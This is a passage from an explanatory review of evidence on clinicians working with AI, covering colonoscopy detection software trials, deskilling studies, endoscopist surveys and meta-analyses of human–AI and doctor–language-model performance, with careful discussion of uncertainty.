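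The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 41.8% before endoscopists used the software and 40.1% with it. They found 0.89 adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.78 with it. Endoscopists who had started with low detection rates did not catch up with the others, and procedures took about as long as before.

The figures are too imprecise to support Ladabaum and colleagues' claim that these results "contrast sharply" with those of randomised trials. After adjustment for patient characteristics and for changes at the other five units, the odds of finding an adenoma were 14% higher with the software, with a 95% interval from 17% lower to 56% higher. From a starting ADR of 41.8%, that interval runs from a fall of four or five percentage points to a rise of 11. The average gain in the 48 pooled randomised trials, 6.7 points, is well within that range.

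Other clinics have reported improvements. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* describes a rural US centre where the combined ADR of three endoscopists who were not gastroenterologists rose from 30.1% to 35.8%. The study had no control units, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* found almost no gain among endoscopists with low detection rates (19.3% without AI and 20.0% with it) and a larger gain among those with high rates (39.2% without and 45.8% with). The researchers suggest that the software helps little if the endoscopist does not inspect the bowel carefully. Each group contained only two endoscopists.

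### What the Stanford endoscopists thought

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, asked the 24 Stanford endoscopists about their experience. After the trial, 22 answered a survey before learning the result, and 21 answered a second survey after learning it. The researchers also interviewed 11.

Most said that, before the trial, they had expected technology to support their work, had been enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy, and had believed it was in patients' interest (82% to 87% for each). Their attitudes were similar afterwards, although 57% had turned off the sound that accompanied the green box. The result surprised 62% of them, and the second survey asked whether they agreed with several possible explanations for it.

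| Possible explanation | Endoscopists who agreed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| The software did not find many polyps that endoscopists would have missed | 13 (62%) |
| The box appeared so often that endoscopists may have ignored it | 7 (33%) |
| Endoscopists relaxed their effort to expose the bowel lining | 6 (29%) |
| The result was a chance outlier | 5 (24%) |
| Endoscopists almost always decided that marked bumps were not polyps | 4 (19%) |

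The surveys and the high rate of use make it unlikely that the trial failed because endoscopists distrusted AI or refused to use it. But endoscopists who were enthusiastic about AI did not necessarily trust GI Genius. Only half of the respondents said that before using it they had trusted it to detect polyps visible on the screen, compared with 81% afterwards. They reported their earlier attitudes from memory, because Watkins and colleagues had avoided asking questions before the trial that might influence how the endoscopists worked.

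The surveys could not test whether endoscopists looked less carefully. Trusting the software could make them less careful, because someone who expects it to catch every polyp has less reason to search. About half of the respondents thought it had made them concentrate more on exposing the lining, but people may not notice when they are paying less attention. Their impressions of their own performance were also unreliable. In the first survey, 43% thought the software had improved their performance, but only two people thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed.

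Endoscopists with the highest detection rates were the most likely to suspect that their colleagues had become less careful. They may know more about what careful inspection requires, but the pattern could easily be due to chance, because each group had about seven people and the surveys included many questions. Unchanged procedure times don't show whether inspection became less careful, because endoscopists could have spent time dismissing false alarms instead of looking behind folds.

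Watkins and colleagues suspect that failing to bring a polyp into view is a bigger problem than overlooking one on the screen. Endoscopists in randomised trials know that researchers are watching, and may expose more of the lining when the software is on. Such a change in behaviour can't easily explain the result of a double-blind trial of 1,010 patients by Wang and colleagues, in which endoscopists found adenomas in more patients when using the real software than when using a sham system that marked only harmless structures resembling polyps. However, the sham marks may have distracted endoscopists and made the real software look better.

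### False alarms, eye movements and switching off

Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, measured how endoscopists respond when a mark appears on the video. They had 21 endoscopists inspect 14 ten-second clips of colonoscopies, using a game controller to move forwards or backwards at their own speed. In six clips a circle marked a real polyp, and in the other eight it marked something harmless, such as bubbles, mucus or a wrinkle in the bowel wall. The researchers had placed the circles by hand to imitate an AI.

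The endoscopists slowed down within about half a second of a circle appearing, whether or not it marked a polyp, and stayed slow for longer when it did. On average, they took 19 seconds to reach a correct decision and 27 seconds to reach a wrong one, perhaps because the clips they got wrong were harder. They judged 14% of the marked polyps to be harmless. Software can therefore find a polyp without benefiting the patient, because the endoscopist may leave it in place.

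These decision times can't be typical of real colonoscopies. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite studies with 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief. At 19 seconds each, they would take more than eight minutes, about as long as endoscopists in the Taiwanese trial spent withdrawing the tube without AI, so endoscopists must be dismissing most of them at a glance. Campion, O'Connor and Lahiff (2024), in *Human-artificial intelligence interaction in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, report that there may be as many as 25 false alarms for each correct one. Quick dismissal is sensible at that rate, but an endoscopist who has just dismissed 25 false alarms may also dismiss the correct one. Rex, in *Another real world U.S. trial of computer aided detection fails to impress*, summarises a survey at a large US referral centre in which 82% of respondents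 complained of too many false alarms and 58% found the software distracting.

The experiment by Van Berkel and colleagues could not show whether endoscopists search less carefully when the software marks nothing, because every clip contained a mark. A 2022 eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues offers some evidence, as endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used detection software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret this as a sign that endoscopists might come to depend too much on the software. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers became worse at detecting cancers when they expected AI support.

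Moving the eyes less is not necessarily harmful, because endoscopists can notice a coloured box even at the edge of their vision. But they may overlook polyps that the software fails to mark. Eye tracking also measures only how endoscopists search the screen, not how thoroughly they steer the camera, which Watkins and colleagues consider more important.

Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about how they used CADe. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert and said the software made them less afraid of missing polyps. Those in mid-career looked for polyps themselves and used the software to catch any they missed, and had learned to ignore false alarms. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it because they found the alerts distracting and saw little benefit, although several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

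These differences are only suggestive because there were so few people at each career stage. They show one way a product can do well in a trial but poorly in practice, since a trial protocol keeps the software on and clinicians may otherwise leave it off. That can't explain the Stanford result, though, because endoscopists there hardly ever left it off. No one in the Canadian interviews relied on the software alone, so the study doesn't show how common serious over-reliance is.

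### The Polish deskilling study

Budzyń and colleagues studied endoscopists working without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced the detection software ENDO-AID in late 2021 for a randomised trial called ACCEPT. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

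The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction to give endoscopists time to get used to it. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The table shows the results for each centre, with the figures for the later period calculated from the totals in the paper.

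| Centre | ADR before AI | ADR afterwards, on days without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 |

ADR fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. It also fell much more among the five female endoscopists, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male ones, from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, about 40 more patients would have had an adenoma detected, about 26 of them patients of the five women. The paper does not explain this difference. The cause may have been something particular to a few endoscopists or their patients, so the study is weak evidence that ADR would fall by six points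 wherever experienced doctors start using AI.

Endoscopists showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall or rise of about half.

The London gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

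### Did AI cause the fall?

Differences between the two groups of patients are one possible cause. More of the later patients were men (45% compared with 38%), which should have raised ADR, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, the result hardly changed, but the adjustment was fairly crude because it split patients' ages only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the later group could have had a lower risk of adenomas for reasons they could not measure.

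Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, a total that includes procedures done with and without AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have had less worrying symptoms than those the centres had seen promptly.

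Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could have distorted the comparison. Endoscopists might also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the tube. But their total workload may not have grown, because they had stopped performing screening colonoscopies, which the study did not count.

On days with AI, ADR was 25.3%, higher than on AI-free days but lower than the 28.4% recorded before the software arrived. In the pooled randomised trials, ENDO-AID raised ADR by about a quarter, so the same endoscopists seeing similar patients should have reached about 36%. They may have lost enough skill to do worse with AI than they once did without it. But if the later patients were a fifth less likely to have a detectable adenoma, ADR without AI would have fallen to 22.7% with no change in the endoscopists, and the software could then have raised it to 25.3%.

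Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, suggests in Healthcare in Europe that using AI may also have made endoscopists worse at working without it in earlier randomised trials, which would have exaggerated its benefit. If so, a trial could report a gain even though patients were no better off than before the clinic started using AI. The Polish figures are consistent with this, but they can't show that it happened elsewhere.

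Budzyń and colleagues point out that the study was short and the endoscopists were veterans, which is a good argument against the idea that their skills drifted for some unrelated reason. It doesn't rule out seasonal changes, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises, or other changes at the centres. The Stanford researchers could check for such changes at units without the software, but the Polish study had no comparable centres.

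Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain why rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest. But it can explain the overall fall only if the earlier rates across all four centres together were unusually high by chance, and the confidence interval suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

### Contrary results from 2026

A Norwegian study found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used GI Genius, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

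| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the software, but did not clearly keep the improvement afterwards. The experienced ones hardly changed. Their odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting drop as large as the 31% fall in odds in the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for these six endoscopists, but the result doesn't rule out a smaller one.

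The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian one did not count polyps smaller than five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding the tiniest adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may be temporary. The inexperienced Norwegians were also still learning. They performed their last-phase colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, so improvement through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

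Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, in which detection without AI did not decline after a clinic introduced the software. Endoscopists with high detection rates improved. The long period makes this result hard to interpret too, because they might have improved more without AI.

### Loss of skill or less effort

All these studies measure how many patients had a polyp detected, which depends on both ability and effort. Lower detection without AI could mean that endoscopists can no longer find some polyps even when they try hard, or that they still could but inspect the bowel less carefully on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible", which describes reduced effort better than lost skill, although their paper's title refers to deskilling.

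What a hospital should do depends on whether endoscopists are losing skill or making less effort. Regular practice without AI might preserve skills, while feedback on how thoroughly endoscopists inspect the bowel might be enough to restore effort. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Mori says that there is no established way to prevent deskilling and that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

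The Norwegian result could be explained by reduced effort, if endoscopists search less carefully with the software but resume careful searching once they know it is gone. It could also be explained by a loss of skill that they soon regained with practice. Most endoscopists performed about 100 or more colonoscopies in the last phase, so a short dip at the start might hardly affect the average.

Researchers could test whether AI causes a decline by randomly assigning endoscopists, rather than patients, to work with or without it for several months, and then having everyone work without it. Changes in season or national screening policy would affect both groups. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works under both conditions. These trials need fewer people, but a lasting loss of skill could carry over into the period without AI and make the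 difference look smaller.

The trial would also need measurements that separate ability from effort. Endoscopists could take a test on recorded videos before and after the period with AI, knowing they would be scored. During their routine colonoscopies, software could record how long they inspected the bowel and how much of the lining they brought into view, without marking anything on the screen. A colleague who had not used AI could then re-examine some of the patients, and video of the first examination would show whether the polyps that the first endoscopist missed had appeared on the screen.

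| Measurement after a period with AI | If endoscopists recognise polyps less well | If they inspect less carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a video test when trying hard | Falls | Stays the same |
| Inspection time and lining shown in routine work | Stay the same | One or both fall |
| Polyps missed in routine work | More that appeared on the screen | More that never appeared, or appeared only briefly |
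| Detection after the software is gone for good | Recovers gradually, if at all | May recover at once |

Endoscopists could also lose skill at steering the camera, which a video test would not detect. In routine work, this loss of skill would look like carelessness, so an examiner would need to watch some live colonoscopies in which the endoscopist was trying to do well. The trial would need at least 820 routine colonoscopies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. The actual number would be higher because some endoscopists find many more adenomas than others, whether or not they have used AI.

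## Pooled analyses across many studies

The largest meta-analyses of experiments on people and AI find that people working with an AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. These analyses mix medicine with many other tasks. The meta-analyses of doctors using language models are much smaller and provide little evidence on whether doctors using the AI do better than the AI alone.

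### 106 experiments on people and AI

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments tested several conditions or scored people in several ways, so there were 370 comparisons in total. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting fake hotel reviews.

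The researchers used Hedges' g to put such different tasks on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

On average, the human with AI did better than the human alone (augmentation) by a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), or 6.4 points in this example. There was no synergy on average, because the human with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a g of 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), or 2.3 points.

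Results varied widely around that average. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human with AI did better than both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). Under the researchers' model, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss, so the average is a poor predictor for any one tool or task.

In about nine out of ten comparisons, people made a decision by choosing among options or giving a number. These tasks, which include most diagnosis, showed an average loss of 0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). Tasks in which people created something, such as text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but there were only 34 comparisons and the interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

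### Why it matters who is better alone

The result depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the two together did better than the human alone by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71).

A small example shows why losses are to be expected when people can't tell which opinion is right. Suppose a person and an AI judge 100 cases and disagree on 30. The better of the two is right in 20 of the disagreements and the other in 10. Both are right on 60 of the 70 cases where they agree, so the better one scores 80 alone and the other 70.

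| | Person alone | AI alone | Person who accepts 30% of all differing advice | Person who accepts 50% of correct and 20% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is better | 70 | 80 | 73 | 78 |
| Person is better | 80 | 70 | 77 | 81 |

As in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, someone who can't tell good advice from bad scores between what they and the AI would each score alone. Because they usually keep their own answers, they finish seven cases behind the AI when it is better, but only three behind their own solo score when they are better. The person in the last column recognises correct advice equally well in both rows. They still score below the AI when it is better, but they improve on their own solo score when it is worse.

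As a further reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI's own score. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have recognised some of the AI's mistakes, since choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have given a score between 73% and 81%. They could have reached 69% on the hotel reviews without this ability, by accepting 78% of the differing advice at random.

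The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI alone outperformed the human alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Weighting the gain of 0.46 when the human was better and the loss of 0.54 when the AI was better by how often each occurred gives −0.21, close to the published average. If the human had been better in half of the comparisons, the same calculation would give −0.04.

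### What the data say about medicine

Vaccaro and colleagues did not publish a separate average for medical tasks. The studies they pooled include Reverberi and colleagues' colonoscopy experiment, Tschandl and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, and one in which clinicians chose antidepressants. Some of the subgroups they did report resemble medical diagnosis in some ways.

| Subgroup | Comparisons | Human with AI, against the better of the two alone |
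|---|---|---|
| Tasks with images | 164 | 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) |
| AI based on deep learning | 198 | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) |
| Choice among several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) |

Most current image-reading software uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers), so the first two rows are more relevant to a radiologist than the overall loss of 0.23. They suggest that people and AI together did about as well as the better of the two alone. But the image tasks also include satellite pictures and photographs of birds, and the subgroups overlap. The difference between the last two rows fits the earlier finding that a bare yes or no from the AI gives people little help in deciding whether to trust its answer or their own, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

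*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limited its analysis to 52 studies in clinical settings and similarly found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and clinicians benefited more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they made an initial judgement first. The finding about order is less secure than one from a randomised comparison, because studies that used different orders also used different tasks and tools. In the think-aloud experiment by Yin and colleagues, physicians were most accurate when they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

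### Objections from reviewers and later critics

One reviewer of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper objected, in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors, which barely affect an average score. Suppose that an AI alone makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses, five of them dangerous, while a doctor using the AI makes 60, only one of them dangerous. The AI alone is more accurate, but patients are less likely to suffer a dangerous mistake with the doctor.

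Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and also recommended that experiments weigh errors by how serious they are. They noted that the right comparison is with the human alone when full automation is not an option. Neither the objection nor the reply shows that doctors catch the rare, serious errors. They may not, since radiologists in some experiments searched less carefully when an AI reported nothing.

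Another reviewer disliked the draft's use of "weak synergy" for doing better than the human alone, pointing out that by that standard people also have synergy with Google and PowerPoint. The researchers changed the term to "human augmentation". A third reviewer worried that a single average concealed whether the human or the AI had been better alone, so the researchers added separate analyses for each case.

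Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, later re-examined the same 74 studies and criticized how little chance participants had to learn. In a typical study, people did 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies had conditions that gave people this feedback.

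| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

It makes sense that people need to see results before they can learn when an explanation is reliable. But only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that many experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the right answer, so it is unfair to blame them for poor judgement.

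In medicine, feedback is often slow or ambiguous. A radiologist may not learn for months, or ever, whether a dismissed shadow was cancer. Even immediate feedback isn't always enough. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians learned at once whether each imaginary patient had recovered, but kept believing an AI's meaningless labels.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the first analysis made predictions rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons from many fields.

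People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the comparisons, or 9%, measured the AI alone as well. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding the experiments that the researchers identified as outliers reduced the gap to 0.20. Giving people and the AI separate parts of a task was associated with better results, and three experiments in the first analysis had provided tentative evidence of the same pattern. In one of those, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 75% for the therapists, 87% for the AI and 93% for the two together.

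The new analysis shares almost no studies with the old one, so it is a fairly independent confirmation. It was automated, which could have introduced errors. A second AI model checked samples of 30 papers and found no wrong numbers, but it disagreed with 10% of the decisions at the first screening and 17% at full-text review. The full-text disagreements arose when the second model couldn't open the paper.

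### Doctors using language models

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies in which 498 physicians made 7,274 case assessments. Using a language model improved physicians' accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). If the standard deviation were ten percentage points, that would be a gain of two points. Both residents and fully trained physicians benefited, but the size of the benefit varied substantially between studies. The analysis compares physicians only with other physicians, so it provides evidence of augmentation but cannot test for synergy.

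In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used narrower criteria and found ten peer-reviewed studies. No pooled result drew on more than three of them. In the two that measured accuracy in diagnosis or interpretation, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74. A doctor who is right half the time can't become more than twice as accurate, so this interval includes almost every possible result. Two studies are also too few to show how much results differ between settings.

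Two other studies scored diagnosis and management together. Clinicians with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher (0.7 to 9.1), but Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could range from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. They found no overall time savings. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not consistently outperform it.

Wang and colleagues also report factual error rates of about 26% to 36% in what clinicians wrote with a model's help. These errors offset some of the improvement in the quality of documentation. The rates don't measure how many diagnoses were wrong, but they suggest that clinicians left many of the model's mistakes uncorrected or added their own.

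Both meta-analyses cover studies up to June 2025 and probably share some trials, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. Neither includes the later experiment with GPT-5.4.

### A review of five randomised trials

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) was meant to include only randomised trials in which licensed health professionals made diagnoses with or without AI. It lists five trials, published between 2021 and 2023. The average improvement was 0.18 (0.003 to 0.362). Without the trial that had the largest effect, the average falls to 0.14 and is no longer statistically significant.

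The review contains too many errors for anyone to rely on this average. It describes one trial as a test of chest X-ray software in 7,200 patients, but the article it cites is about bleeding in the brain. For another trial, it gives the journal and article number of *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), but a different title and mostly different authors. It says 58 physicians took part in that trial, whereas Harada and colleagues report 22 in a companion analysis.

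The review's figures are also inconsistent. It includes five trials, but its breakdown by specialty adds up to six. It gives an average of 0.381 for four of the trials and 0.022 for the fifth, the small one by Harada and colleagues. For a simple weighted average to equal the overall figure of 0.18, that one trial would need about 55% of the weight.

Trials of this kind are scarce, but the review's count of five is probably too low. Its search ran until March 2026, yet it omits the 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues, which appears to meet the criteria because it randomised physicians and measured how often their final diagnoses were correct.

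### What an average can hide

Hedges' g makes different studies comparable only in a limited sense. If AI raises accuracy by five percentage points, g is 1.0 when the standard deviation is five points and 0.33 when it is 15. The same gain therefore looks three times as large among clinicians whose scores are closer together. The measure also counts gains in speed and gains in accuracy equally. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently across healthcare tasks, so averaging only medical studies would not remove this problem. The colonoscopy meta-analyses largely avoid it because their trials involved the same procedure and reported the same outcome.

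Averages also combine old systems with new ones. In the 2024 analysis, the average result for humans working with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. The later average for generative AI was −0.35, which does not fit a pattern of steady progress.

Researchers and journals may be more likely to publish favourable results. In both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments tended to show larger gains over the human alone, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The averages of 0.64 and 0.53 may therefore be too high. Neither analysis showed clear signs of this problem in the comparison with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. If researchers do prefer to publish successes, the true losses in that comparison could be larger than the published ones.

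Studies least often report how the AI performs alone. Researchers who do report it may have chosen tasks on which they expected the AI to do well, so their results may not hold for the nine-tenths of comparisons on generative AI that omit it. Studies that use stored images or written cases could easily fill this gap, because running the AI by itself on the same cases requires no extra clinicians.
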